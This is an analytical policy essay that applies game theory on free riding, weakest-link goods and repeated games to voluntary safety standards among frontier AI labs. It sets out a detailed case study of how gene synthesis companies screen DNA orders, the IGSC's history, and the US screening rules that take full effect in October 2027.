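# Can voluntary safety and provenance standards among AI labs survive a single defector?

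## How one firm can undo a voluntary standard

A voluntary standard is a safeguard that firms agree to apply though no law requires it. Since 2023, frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable general AI models, have promised to test models for dangerous abilities before release, build in safeguards against misuse, and label AI-made content so that people can tell where it came from. Chemical makers and nuclear power companies made comparable promises decades earlier. The safeguards take money and time, and for the most part no law requires every rival to spend as much of either.

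Suppose six labs build comparable models. Five of them hold each new model back for three months of safety testing, and the sixth releases at once. The sixth gets a three-month lead on every product and probably takes some of the others' customers. If the other five's testing leads the public to trust AI products, or regulators to see no urgent need to step in, the sixth benefits from that too. It is then unclear whether the five will keep testing, and whether anyone is safer if they do.

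Whether a standard keeps its members and whether it prevents harm are separate questions. The five labs may go on testing for years while the sixth lab's model causes the harm the tests were meant to prevent. The agreement may also dissolve without that harm occurring, because a regulator takes over its rules or the firms keep the safeguard for their own reasons.

It also matters whether the sixth lab never joined, joined and then left, or signed but does not comply. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, argued that staying out of a treaty is a harder problem than joining and then cheating. The worst a signatory can do by cheating is what it would do outside the treaty, so a threat strong enough to stop it from leaving is also strong enough to stop it from cheating. This argument holds only if cheating is as visible as leaving, and far fewer people can tell whether a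 lab ran its tests properly than can read a list of signatories.

### Free riding

The sixth lab is free riding, which means it benefits from the others' safeguards without paying for its own. *The Logic of Collective Action* (Olson, 1965) gives the classic account of why this is so common. The economist Mancur Olson argued that a group with a common interest will not necessarily act on it, even if every member would gain, as people had previously assumed it would. In a large group, each member gets the benefit whether or not it contributes, and its own contribution barely changes the total, so a self-interested member contributes nothing. Large groups act together only when members are coerced or when those who contribute get a separate reward.

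A lab with a larger share of the market has more reason to pay for a safeguard on its own. Suppose a safeguard costs a lab $1 million a year and brings the industry $5 million a year in public trust, shared in proportion to market share. One of ten equal labs would get back $0.5 million, so it won't pay for the safeguard. One of two equal labs would get back $2.5 million, so it will. If the labs are unequal, one with 40 percent of the market would get back $2 million and would pay even if nobody else did, while its small rivals benefit without paying. Olson (2008), in *collective action*, a dictionary entry that restates the theory, calls this last pattern the "exploitation of the great by the small". The entry also describes what he called selective incentives, which reward or punish members according to whether they have contributed. Professional associations use certification, referrals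 and insurance in this way.

Economists call a situation a prisoner's dilemma when each firm does better by defecting, whatever the others do, even though all would do better if all complied than if all defected. People inside the labs describe their position in similar terms. In 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition for an international way to slow AI development. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, the signatories acknowledged that competitive pressure prevents any lab from slowing down alone.

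### Protection that adds up, and protection that doesn't

In Olson's argument, contributions add up, so five labs produce five times as much trust as one. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that many shared goods work differently. Some depend on the smallest contribution, as a chain depends on its weakest link, and others depend on the largest, as when one participant's success is enough for everybody.

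If five labs score 8 out of 10 for effort and a sixth scores 0, the sum is 40 out of 60 and the minimum is 0. Protection against labs' own accidents depends roughly on the sum, since five careful labs and one careless one will have fewer accidents than six careless ones. Protection against misuse depends more on the minimum, because a person who wants help with something dangerous needs only one willing supplier. This is why a gene synthesis company that screens its DNA orders has to worry about the company that doesn't.

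Hirshleifer found that much less of a public good goes unsupplied when its level depends on the weakest contribution than when it depends on the sum of all contributions. Under the weakest-link rule, a firm that slacks reduces its own protection, and other firms' efforts can't make up for it. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested the theory in experiments with people and found the pattern it predicts, with the least free riding under the weakest-link rule.

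This is good news only if all the parties want the protection about equally. Under the weakest-link rule, effort above the minimum is wasted, so each party matches the lowest effort among the others, up to the level it would have chosen for itself. Varian shows in *System Reliability and Free Riding* that the party with the least to gain per dollar of cost therefore sets the level for everyone. When costs differ, adding parties makes a weakest-link system less reliable, because each newcomer may set a new minimum, whereas it makes a system that depends on total effort more reliable.

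Under Varian's matching rule, if one lab makes no effort, the best response for every purely self-interested lab is to make none either. The standard then stops providing protection, and members leave because they no longer benefit from it. Some labs have put a version of matching in writing, as Anthropic did when it changed its safety policy in 2026. In practice, a standard with a weak link depends on the other reasons a lab will often have to keep a safeguard, such as the risk of lawsuits, the wishes of its staff, or the risk of accidents that would hurt its own business.

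### A promise that comes up again every year

Labs compete year after year, so a lab thinking of quitting the standard has to consider how the others will respond. In a hypothetical example, each lab earns 10 a year while all of them comply. A lab that quits alone earns 14 for one year, because it saves the cost of complying and gets to market sooner. The others then quit too, and every lab earns 6 a year from then on because customers trust the products less.

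Whether quitting pays depends on how much the lab cares about later years. Economists express this as a discount factor, the weight a firm gives next year's earnings relative to this year's. At 0.9, a dollar next year counts as 90 cents now. In the example quitting brings an extra 4 once and costs 4 in every year that follows. Write δ for the discount factor. The later years together have a weight of δ + δ² + δ³ and so on, which comes to δ/(1 − δ), so complying is at least as good as quitting when

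4 × δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 4, that is, when δ ≥ 0.5.

The general rule is to divide the one-year gain from cheating by the difference between what the cheat earns that year and what it earns after the collapse. Here that is (14 − 10)/(14 − 6) = 0.5. *The economics of international agreements* (Barrett, 1995) uses the same rule for environmental treaties.

If a permanent outsider takes business from the labs that comply, they earn 8 a year instead of 10. A complying lab that also quits earns 11 for a year, and then 6 a year once the rest give up. The temptation to quit shrinks from 4 to 3, but the threshold rises to 0.6 because the outsider has made the agreement less worth keeping. A collapse would now cost each complying lab only 2 a year instead of 4. If the outsider takes so much business that the compliers earn only 5, they would be better off after a collapse, and no amount of patience will keep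 them in the agreement. A patient lab then has more reason to leave than an impatient one, since it gives more weight to the later years at 6.

At an interest rate of 10 percent the discount factor is about 0.91, well above the thresholds of 0.5 and 0.6, and the rate would have to reach 100 percent to bring it down to 0.5. But anything that shortens the time firms expect to stay in the market has the same effect as impatience. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a report for the European Commission on how firms keep prices high without an explicit agreement, applies this to drastic innovation. If there is an even chance each year that a breakthrough wipes out the present firms, a discount factor of 0.9 acts like one of 0.45. In the example above, even the agreement without an outsider would then fail. Frontier labs expect breakthroughs of roughly this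 kind, so their effective discount factor may be much lower than their borrowing costs suggest.

### What the example leaves out

The example depends on three assumptions: everyone sees a defection at once, the labs are equal, and the only penalty is the collapse of the standard.

Slow detection makes quitting more attractive. If the others need two years to notice and react, the quitter collects 14 twice, and the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.71. With four years, it rises to 0.84. The problem is worse when nobody can tell cheating from bad luck. Ivaldi and colleagues describe a model in which each firm sees only its own sales, so a year without sales may mean that a rival cut its price or that demand dried up. The firms have to respond to bad years with a temporary price war even when nobody cheated, because otherwise any firm could cheat and blame weak demand. A nominal member of a safety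 standard can hide cheating in a similar way, because most years pass without a disaster whether or not it did the tests.

Firms of unequal size need different amounts of patience to keep to an agreement. In the price-setting game of Ivaldi and colleagues, a firm with a fifth of the market keeps to the agreement only if its discount factor is at least 0.8, while its larger rival needs just 0.2. The small firm needs more patience because it has more business to take from its rival and less to lose. They caution that market shares usually reflect something deeper, such as a difference in costs, and suggest that people may use "maverick" to mean a firm whose costs are so different from the others' that it does not want to take part.

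The penalty for quitting is collapse, which hurts the labs that impose it as much as the one that provoked it. The quitter knows that they could all return to 10 a year by cooperating again. If the others forgive after one year, a lab that quits gains 4 now and loses 4 a year later, so any lab that discounts the future at all will quit. If they hold out for two years, the threshold is 0.62. In his report for the FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, Barrett rejected the threat of permanent collapse because all the parties, punishers included, would want to renegotiate after a defection. His 1998 paper adds that the more parties have to join in punishing one defector, the more they harm themselves in total, and beyond some number of parties the threat stops being believable.

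A penalty that falls on the defector alone avoids this. In the example, a fine or a loss of customers worth a little more than 4 a year removes the temptation to defect at any level of patience, and the other labs keep their safeguards throughout. Barrett points to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which restricts trade between its parties and countries outside it. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change had no such measure against free riders. For AI labs, it is hard to find someone who can impose the penalty, especially on an outsider that has signed nothing. Customers, insurers and governments can, but a group of competitors mostly can't, except by expelling a member.

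### Why a few firms find it easier

Market concentration, the degree to which a few firms hold most of a market, helps a voluntary standard. The textbook illustration comes from price-setting. Suppose n identical firms keep the price of a product high and split the profit evenly. Each gets 1/n of the profit every year for as long as the arrangement lasts, which is worth (1/n)/(1 − δ). A firm that slightly undercuts the rest takes the whole profit for one year, and then a price war leaves it with nothing. Holding the price is the better choice if

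δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

The threshold is therefore 0.5 for two firms, 0.67 for three and 0.8 for five. With more firms, a cheat can take business from more rivals and gives up a smaller share of future profit. According to Ivaldi and colleagues, the two-firm threshold also rises from 0.5 to 0.67 if there is a 50% chance in each period that an outsider enters at the competitive price.

The formula behind the 0.8 threshold assumes that the cheat takes the entire market. A lab that drops its safety tests does not, so the formula doesn't give the patience that five AI labs need. In one of Barrett's models, where countries share the benefit of cutting pollution and each pays for its own cuts, the threshold is 0.5 for any number of countries. The number of countries still matters in that model because a large group cannot credibly threaten to wreck its own agreement to punish one member. The limit on group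 size varies with the problem. In a 1998 paper, Barrett finds that for some problems even three countries are too many, while for others 200 can cooperate, though cooperation on that scale holds only when there is little to gain from it.

### Agreements that hold without everyone

A defection doesn't have to bring down the whole agreement. d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues (1983), in *On the stability of collusive price leadership*, studied an industry in which some firms form a cartel and hold back output to raise the price, while the rest sell as much as they like at that price. They proved that with a finite number of identical firms there is always a stable cartel, one that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. This is true even though outsiders always earn more than members, which would seem to give every member a reason to leave. They quote the economist George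 Stigler's observation that the promoter of a merger gets from each firm "almost every encouragement, in fact, except participation". But when a member leaves a small cartel, the price falls, and the lower price cancels what the firm hoped to gain. In their worked example, the stable cartel has exactly three members in any industry of four or more firms.

Barrett reached the same number, three, for pollution treaties. In the FAO report's table for ten identical countries, each earns 3,800 with no treaty and 20,000 if all ten sign. A country that then drops out earns 32,600, while the nine left behind get 16,600 each. Countries keep gaining by leaving until three are left. Those three earn 4,600 each, and the seven free riders earn 6,200 each. None of the three would gain by leaving, because the remaining two would cut pollution less and the leaver would still earn 4,600. A fourth country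 would earn 5,600 by joining, less than the 6,200 it earns outside.

The treaty therefore survives its defectors, but it achieves only about 12 percent of what full cooperation would have brought. Barrett's *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) analyses both this kind of model and a repeated game, and concludes that such treaties can do little when many countries share the resource.

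Three large labs might well sustain a standard on these terms, even with several free riders. Their partial coalition would provide part of the benefit if each lab's efforts add to the total protection, but none if protection is only as strong as the weakest lab. In the second case, members would bear the burden of a safeguard that any wrongdoer could avoid by using a lab outside the coalition.

### A race with a finish line

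The repeated game gives firms a reason to behave because they will compete again next year. Some people in AI doubt that they will, since the first lab to build a sufficiently powerful system might win for good. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled that situation in *Racing to the Precipice*. Each of n teams has a capability set by chance and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, so precautions slow it down, and the highest score wins. The winner's system works as intended with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. Enmity measures how much a team minds losing, from 0, where it doesn't care who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

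Suppose capabilities range from 0 to 1, enmity is full, and no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Two teams will each choose a safety level of 0.5, which makes the chance of disaster 50 percent. Five teams will each choose 0.2, which raises it to 80 percent. This happens even if the newcomers aren't reckless, because every team, including the original two, takes fewer precautions when it has more competitors. Halving the enmity reduces the risk to zero for two teams and to 60 percent for five.

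In this setting, the risk rises to 67 percent for two teams and 83 percent for five if the teams learn their own capabilities, or everyone's. Visibility helps in the repeated game because it lets labs see whether a rival is complying, but it is dangerous for them to see how close behind the rival is. An inspector who checks a lab's safeguards may well learn both.

The results have exceptions. Adding teams can lower the danger when capability counts for much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability, because the winner of a larger field is less likely to be a weak team that gambled. The model is also very simple, with teams that choose once, cannot punish each other, and have no agreement to break. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that coordination could move teams away from the dangerous outcome, and that trust between teams, shared technology and mergers would help.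 The model is best read as a limiting case for a voluntary standard, since promises about future conduct restrain labs less as they come to believe that a decisive finish is near.

### Five questions for every case

The models disagree about how much patience a standard needs and how many firms can share one, but they turn on the same few facts. Anyone can ask about these facts in DNA synthesis, chemicals, nuclear power, printing or AI:

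1. How many firms matter? The count should include every firm whose conduct could change the result, whether or not it signed, along with those that could soon enter.
2. Can defection be seen? It makes a difference who can see it, how quickly, and whether they can tell it from an honest failure.
3. What does compliance cost? Lost time and lost customers belong in the figure. For AI labs they may well be larger than the bill for the safeguard itself.
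4. How much harm can one defector do? If protection adds up across firms, the harm is roughly the defector's share of the market. If it depends on the weakest link, even a very small firm can do all of it.
5. What sanction or backstop exists? A sanction is a cost that falls on the firm that breaks the standard, such as expulsion, lost insurance or a fine. A regulatory backstop is a law, a regulator, or a credible threat of either, that acts when the voluntary standard fails.

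## Gene synthesis companies that screen DNA orders

Gene synthesis companies make DNA to order. A researcher enters a gene's sequence on a company's website and pays by card. The company builds the strand from nucleotides, the chemical "letters" of DNA, copies it in bacteria and ships it by express mail. In *Double-Edged DNA*, Tucker (2010) counted about 50 companies that sold gene-length DNA, mostly in the United States, Germany and China. Customers use the DNA to study how cells work and to develop vaccines and drugs.

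Scientists have also used synthetic DNA to rebuild viruses, beginning with poliovirus in 2002. Many of the companies screen their orders to keep dangerous sequences away from people who might misuse them. For most of the past twenty years no law has required screening, and a company that skips it saves money.

### Two checks on an order

Software first compares the ordered sequence with those of known viruses, bacteria and toxins. If it finds a close match, an expert at the company works out what the sequence does and how risky it is. The company also confirms the buyer's identity and institution, checks the name against government lists of banned buyers, and asks what any worrying sequence is for.

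Neither check is much use without the other, because most people who order pathogen DNA have a good reason to. Blue Heron Biotechnology, a company in Washington State that began screening early, had flagged many such orders by 2010 without finding any customer who meant harm. In July 2009 a Japanese government laboratory ordered 30 percent of the genome of Lujo virus, which causes a deadly fever. Blue Heron reviewed the order, concluded that it was legitimate and probably for a vaccine, and filled it.

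A company that screens orders pays experts to investigate customers who nearly always turn out to be honest. If it stopped screening, it would save money immediately, and very likely nothing bad would happen for years.

### From a smallpox order to an industry code

In June 2006 The Guardian reported that one of its journalists had bought a piece of smallpox DNA by mail order, using an invented company name and the address of a house in London. The piece had 78 of the roughly 185,000 letters in the virus's genome, and scientists had helped the journalist choose something as harmless as possible. The article also reported that many companies did not screen their orders, or did so only some of the time. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, think the companies probably took the story as a warning that the public would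 blame the whole industry if someone ever did harm with mail-order DNA.

That summer Blue Heron and six other companies formed a consortium to align their screening practices and to influence regulation before an incident made it unavoidable. A 2004 US law against making smallpox virus defined the virus so broadly that companies feared committing a serious crime by filling an innocent order. The consortium worked out with the FBI how a company could report a suspicious order, but the group relied on volunteers and gradually became inactive.

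Five German companies outside that group founded the International Association Synthetic Biology (IASB) in April 2007, and a year later they began drafting a code of conduct. Under the code, software would compare every order with GenBank, the US government's public database of DNA sequences. Human experts would then judge the closest match, and if it was worrying, the company would investigate the customer before making the DNA. Companies that complied could display a seal of approval. The association planned to renew the certification every year and considered testing members with fake orders, evidently to guard against companies that signed the code but didn't follow it.

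### The dispute of 2009

Human review was the expensive part of the code, and DNA prices were falling. In July 2009 the IASB announced that it would release the final version of the code in November. Soon afterwards two companies outside the association, DNA2.0 in California and GeneArt in Germany, proposed a different standard. According to Tucker, they were the world's two largest suppliers of synthetic genes. Under their proposal, software alone would compare orders with a list of dangerous sequences that the companies would keep up to date. Screening would be faster and cheaper without expert review, but it would miss anything not on the list. Nature described the episode as a "standards war".

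Other people in the field objected that the proposal was weaker than what many companies were already doing. By September its backers had dropped it, but instead of joining the IASB, they held secret meetings with other large suppliers. When the IASB finished its code in November, its five members adopted it, and Generay Biotech of Shanghai soon did too. GeneArt and Blue Heron refused because the code left important technical decisions to an expert group that did not answer to the companies.

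On 19 November 2009, DNA2.0, GeneArt, Blue Heron, Integrated DNA Technologies (IDT) and GenScript announced the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC). Tucker put their combined share of the world market for synthetic genes at more than 80 percent. Under the IGSC's Harmonized Screening Protocol, members compare every order with databases of pathogen sequences. A human expert reviews each match and accepts the order, rejects it, or asks for more information about the customer. Members keep their records for eight years and report suspicious orders to the authorities.

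The protocol therefore included the human review that two of the five founders had tried to drop a few months before. Tucker found the protocol almost identical in substance to the German IASB code. The main difference was that any company could help draft the IASB code, whereas the largest suppliers wrote the IGSC protocol in private. Smaller companies worried that they would have no say in later versions.

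### Why the large companies backed down

Tucker argues that a company had little to gain by not screening. Screening was a small part of a company's costs, so dropping it would hardly lower prices. Pathogen sequences made up only about 1 percent of the market, and illicit orders alone could not keep a company in business. On this view, a company did better by screening no matter what its rivals did, so gene synthesis was never a prisoner's dilemma.

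That claim is too strong, because the two largest suppliers would not have proposed dropping expert review if it had cost next to nothing. Tucker also describes a workshop in January 2010, when the US government was drafting guidelines with a simpler method of comparing sequences. One participant predicted that companies which had argued for fast and cheap screening would adopt the government's method, and that the others would then have to follow to stay competitive. The temptation to weaken screening may have been small in 2009, but people in the industry expected a lower standard to spread if it became respectable.

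Customers gave the companies another reason to screen. The drug maker AstraZeneca already required its DNA suppliers to follow the screening guidelines, and large companies and research institutions could choose among many suppliers. This pressure penalizes only the defector, but it works only on a supplier that wants such customers. An editorial in Nature expressed the hope that companies that didn't comply would be left with only disreputable customers, but conceded that this was only a hope.

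Companies also risked lawsuits. If an attacker used a company's DNA, victims could argue that the company had failed to take reasonable precautions. They would have trouble proving which company had made the DNA, but an accepted industry standard would make it easier to show what a reasonable company should have done. A federal working group had also been drafting guidelines since 2007, and it published them eight days after the IGSC announced its formation.

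It is hard to say which of these pressures mattered most. The two companies dropped their proposal within about two months, before any lawsuit or government rule, so the most likely cause is fear of looking less careful than competitors to large customers and the press. This is an inference, because neither Tucker nor Epstein and colleagues report that a customer threatened to leave. All these pressures affect large, well-known suppliers most, and would barely affect a small company that sells to private buyers in a country without guidelines.

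### Why 80 percent coverage is not 80 percent protection

Suppose that companies with 80 percent of the world's gene synthesis capacity screen their orders and never make a mistake. If a person who wants a dangerous sequence picks suppliers at random, in proportion to their capacity, the chance that the first one doesn't screen is 20 percent. The chance of finding at least one such supplier in five tries is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 percent. Even if coverage rose to 95 percent, that chance would be 23 percent.

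A refusal can also warn other suppliers. IGSC members alert one another to any order that causes significant concern, according to *Next Steps for Access to Safe, Secure DNA Synthesis* (2019), by Diggans and Leproust of the DNA maker Twist Bioscience. If the first refusal leads the police to the buyer, there won't be a second try, and the chance of success stays at 20 percent. Screening companies can thus make their 80 percent share more protective by reporting the orders they refuse.

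Screening by other companies doesn't stop a buyer who knows which suppliers don't screen and orders from one of them. Against that buyer, the system protects only as well as its weakest supplier, whether the companies that screen hold 80 percent of capacity or 99 percent.

One response is to make sure such a buyer can't easily tell which suppliers might let an order through. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad et al., 2026) includes this among the biosecurity group Sentinel Bio's goals for 2030, to be achieved through policies and disclosures that leave enough uncertainty. This goal conflicts with relying on customers to punish careless suppliers. A university that wants to boycott those suppliers needs to know who they are, and a public seal of approval for careful companies also draws attention to those without one. Requiring every company to screen would remove the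 conflict.

### What the 80 percent leaves out

Tucker gave no source for the figure of more than 80 percent. It was the five founders' share of the market for synthetic genes around the time the IGSC began, and it doesn't measure how well they screened. *Competitive Compliance* (Hovde, Weathers and Franz, 2026) cites experts who estimate that 20 percent of synthetic DNA orders go unscreened. Two of the report's writers are on the staff of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, and the third is a visiting fellow at the American Enterprise Institute (AEI). The remaining 80 percent is close to Tucker's figure, but it is a share of orders rather than of sales, and it would include orders that companies outside the IGSC screen.

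Screening looks much less common if one counts companies. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026), in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening*, report that only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide have publicly identifiable screening. Both counts could be right, because a few companies make most of the DNA, and some of the rest may screen without advertising it. But a buyer who picked a supplier at random from the 700 would have about a nine in ten chance of choosing one with no publicly identifiable screening. Sentinel Bio aims for more than 80 percent of companies to screen both orders and customers by 2030. With 700 suppliers, that would take more than 560, roughly eight times the number known to do any screening now.

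Synthetic genes are also only part of the trade in DNA. In 2006 most suppliers sold short strands, and gene-length DNA was a small part of the market. The IGSC protocol covered genes, and did not recommend screening large mixtures of short strands until 2020.

Benchtop synthesizers let a laboratory make its own DNA. A laboratory that owns one has no outside supplier to check its orders, so suppliers' market shares don't account for the DNA it makes. Tucker expected machines that could make accurate gene-length DNA within about a decade and warned that they would weaken the whole system. Manufacturers can build screening into new machines, but it is harder to do anything about those already in use. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University raised this concern when the US government issued new rules in November 2026, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (Wang, 2026), which drew on an article in Science.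 The rules encourage manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy back old machines, but do not require it.

### Cheaper DNA made screening relatively dearer

The team that made poliovirus in 2002 paid more than $10 per nucleotide. The price has since fallen more than a thousandfold, according to *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*. A gene of 1,000 nucleotides that cost more than $10,000 then would cost around $10 now. If screening an average order cost $2, a figure used here only for illustration, that would have been 0.02 percent of the gene's price in 2002 and would be 20 percent today.

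The cost of screening varies a great deal from order to order, because software clears most orders but an expert has to review the rest. In 2019, Diggans and Leproust described the cost of screening as relatively fixed, which made it a growing share of the price of DNA. The software raised many false alarms, and interpreting them generally took someone with a PhD in bioinformatics. They wrote that companies with thin margins or few orders had a strong economic reason not to screen. Respondents to the US health department's 2020 request for comments on its guidelines also said that screening had become a much larger share of the cost of making short strands.

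Companies can now gain by defecting, contrary to Tucker's earlier claim. Gammack, chief executive of Ansa Biotechnologies, a DNA maker that screens, says in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that screening delays some orders and occasionally means turning customers away. Gammack adds that a supplier that skips screening may win the order instead. Zakaria and colleagues call this a classic free-rider problem.

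Several free software tools have lowered the cost of screening, and Hovde and colleagues argue that the remaining cost is modest. Makers of long or difficult sequences spend so much on production that screening hardly affects their prices. Nearly all the suppliers and customers interviewed for *Competitive Compliance* said that the biggest burden was not knowing how much screening was enough. Companies that can't tell whether they screen more than their competitors have a reason to cut back.

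### Members that sign and members that comply

The IGSC has grown well beyond its five founders and now includes BGI and Tsingke Biotech, two major Chinese suppliers. Applicants must run a set of test sequences through their screening systems before they can join. It is less clear whether the consortium tests them again afterwards. In 2019 Diggans and Leproust, whose company was a member and held office in the consortium, urged companies to have skilled outsiders attack their systems regularly. They noted that others had already called for regular tests or outside audits of members, which suggests that the consortium was not routinely retesting them. In 2026 Gammack still called the arrangement largely an honor system.

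Members don't all screen the same way either. Kane and Parker (2024), in *Screening State of Play*, interviewed 18 companies and found they differed in how sensitive their methods were and how they monitored their own performance. A working group of the IGSC proposed a shared set of test sequences in 2024. A separate body took over the work but had not released a test set by June 2026, when Epstein and colleagues published their history.

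Regular testing might turn up results like those of an outside test in October 2023. Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ordered fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 filled the order. IGSC members in the sample filled it at almost the same rate as other companies (12 of 13, compared with 24 of 25).

The IGSC replied that the study was misleading. It said the companies knew the orders were connected to prominent laboratories at MIT, and that its members had screened both the sequences and the customer correctly. But Zakaria and colleagues describe the buyer as a fictitious organisation with no laboratory. If the IGSC is right, some companies may have been less strict because they trusted MIT. The test shows that a customer, a regulator or a fellow member can't infer from a company's membership that its screening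 will stop a determined buyer. It doesn't show that companies would miss an obvious request, because the researchers disguised their orders.

Better tests can lead to fixes in screening software. In October 2025, a team that included Microsoft and the DNA suppliers IDT and Twist reported weaknesses in some screening software and helped develop a patch. In a second round of tests, the software flagged 97 percent of the malicious orders. Here the companies shared the findings instead of disputing them, perhaps because some of them had taken part in the test.

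### From guidance to a condition on research money

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued its first guidance for DNA suppliers in October 2010. The voluntary guidance recommended checks on both customers and sequences. Some people in the industry thought it was weaker than what they already did. A 2015 report from the J. Craig Venter Institute, a genetics research organisation, found that most companies complied, and that federally funded researchers made up a very large share of US customers for gene-length DNA. If those researchers could buy only from suppliers that screened, every supplier that wanted their business would have to screen.

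This would give the US government the same role as AstraZeneca, on a much larger scale. The government took nine years to adopt the idea. In October 2023 HHS revised its guidance to cover shorter sequences, RNA, benchtop machines and users as well as suppliers. The same month President Biden ordered agencies to make screening a condition of research funding. The White House published the resulting framework in 2024. It would require federally funded researchers to buy from suppliers that declared their own compliance, but no agency had settled on a way to verify those declarations.

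The condition was due to take effect on 26 April 2025. President Trump had already cancelled the executive order behind it, and on 5 May he told agencies to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. The new version came 15 months late. Epstein and colleagues found that, in the meantime, academic researchers were unsure which rules applied to them.

The White House issued the replacement on 5 November 2026. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an analysis from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit security organisation, sets out the terms. From October 2027, when the policy is fully in force, anyone with federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA and benchtop machines from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must use screening software verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), check their customers,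 and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will also send them test orders, which amounts to the retesting the voluntary system lacked. New benchtop machines may run only jobs that verified software has authorized, with limited exceptions for offline use.

The penalties fall mainly on buyers. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding at once and be barred from receiving more for up to five years. The violation can also count against the researcher's institution. Universities therefore have a strong reason to police their own purchases.

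The policy does not cover privately funded buyers. An estimated 25 percent of research on human pathogens in the United States has no federal funding, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. A supplier that serves both federally and privately funded buyers may find it simplest to screen everyone, but one that sells only to private buyers gains little by joining. NIST's work also depends on money that Congress may not provide, and a later president can change the policy.

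Two bills would cover the whole US market. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, S. 3741, in January 2026. It would require every company that sells synthetic DNA or benchtop machines in the country to screen orders and customers. A House bill, H.R. 10197, followed on 31 August and went to the Committee on Energy and Commerce, as Policy Soup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026) records. In November, NTI urged Congress to combine the bills and pass a law early in its next term, which begins in January 2027.

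The United Kingdom published voluntary screening guidance in October 2024. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would make screening compulsory for companies that sell in the European Union, with fines of up to 5 percent of annual global revenue. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expect the act to be adopted in 2027. A New Zealand bill that would require screening has stalled in a dispute over genetically modified organisms. China and India, both large markets, have no national screening policy.

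### Why companies that screen ask for a law

In 2021, a technology trade group in Maryland opposed a state bill to certify DNA suppliers, partly because it wanted federal rules instead of a patchwork of state ones. The bill's sponsors withdrew it. By 2026, leaders of US DNA makers were asking for a federal law. They and the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

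A supplier that already screens has much to gain from such a law. Its careless rivals would have to bear the same costs, and it would no longer lose orders to them. It would also be less likely to suffer for their mistakes. People in the industry told Hovde and colleagues that even a near miss could ruin the reputation of every DNA company, including those that had done nothing wrong.

Hovde and colleagues cite a UK analysis that found £3.50 in security benefits for every £1 spent on mandatory screening, mostly from a lower chance of pandemics and other biological disasters. They expect a similar or better ratio in the United States, because larger companies can spread the fixed costs over more orders. Any such figure depends heavily on guesses about how likely a disaster is and how often screening would prevent it. But if the ratio is even roughly right, it helps explain why voluntary screening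 falls short, since the company pays for the screening and nearly all of the benefit goes to other people.

A law could still harm small suppliers, which have fewer orders over which to spread the cost of software and experts. Free tools reduce that burden, and Hovde and colleagues suggest lighter paperwork for start-ups that work closely with each customer. Regulators would have to make sure the lighter paperwork didn't become an exemption for the suppliers a wrongdoer might look for.

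Production might also move abroad. The US government chose voluntary guidelines after 2007 partly because it feared that binding rules would disadvantage American suppliers. Researchers told Hovde and colleagues that US biotechnology companies were already sending more of their cheap bulk orders to China, where only one supplier had declared that it complied with the US framework. A law covering all synthetic DNA sold in the United States would treat foreign and domestic suppliers alike. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that US customers buy 30 to 40 percent of the world's synthetic DNA. They estimate that American rules could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of all orders, since foreign suppliers would want to keep selling to US customers, but the risk from the other half would remain.

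Experts disagree most about capture, the danger that large companies will shape the rules to keep out smaller competitors. Mehta and Hopkins consider it a real risk. Hovde and colleagues think it unlikely, because about four companies already control much of the bulk market through economies of scale, while dozens of smaller ones compete in specialties where screening is a minor cost. Their evidence of industry support comes from interviews with companies and scientists who had spoken out in favor of a law, and who were therefore less likely than others to object to one. Smaller companies also have some reason for concern, because the five largest suppliers wrote the IGSC's standard without them when it was founded. Public test standards from NIST would make it harder for large suppliers to shape a law in the same way.

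Some biosecurity experts doubt that screening achieves much. They argue that universities already oversee dangerous research, that making a virus takes skills people can't buy online, and that there are other ways to obtain a pathogen. If they are right, a supplier that doesn't screen does less harm than the calculations above suggest, but the case for a law is also weaker.

### The five questions

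1. **How many firms matter?** Five companies were enough to set the standard in 2009. To prevent misuse, all 700 or more suppliers matter, and so does every laboratory with a benchtop machine that doesn't screen.
2. **Can defection be seen?** Anyone can find out whether a company has joined the IGSC. Only test orders show whether its screening works, and the voluntary system had no regular ones after entry.
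3. **What does compliance cost?** The cost is modest for large suppliers and heavier for small ones with thin margins. Screening also brings delays and lost orders, and its share of the price has grown as DNA has become cheaper.
4. **How much harm can one defector do?** One small supplier can undo the protection for any buyer who knows about it and has the skill to use what it sells. It does far less damage to the membership. The IGSC has lasted for 17 years and grown while hundreds of companies stayed outside.
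5. **What sanction or backstop exists?** Until recently there were only the demands of large customers, the risk of lawsuits and the prospect of regulation. From October 2027 suppliers without certification will lose their federally funded US customers. Sales to private buyers will stay outside that rule unless Congress acts.

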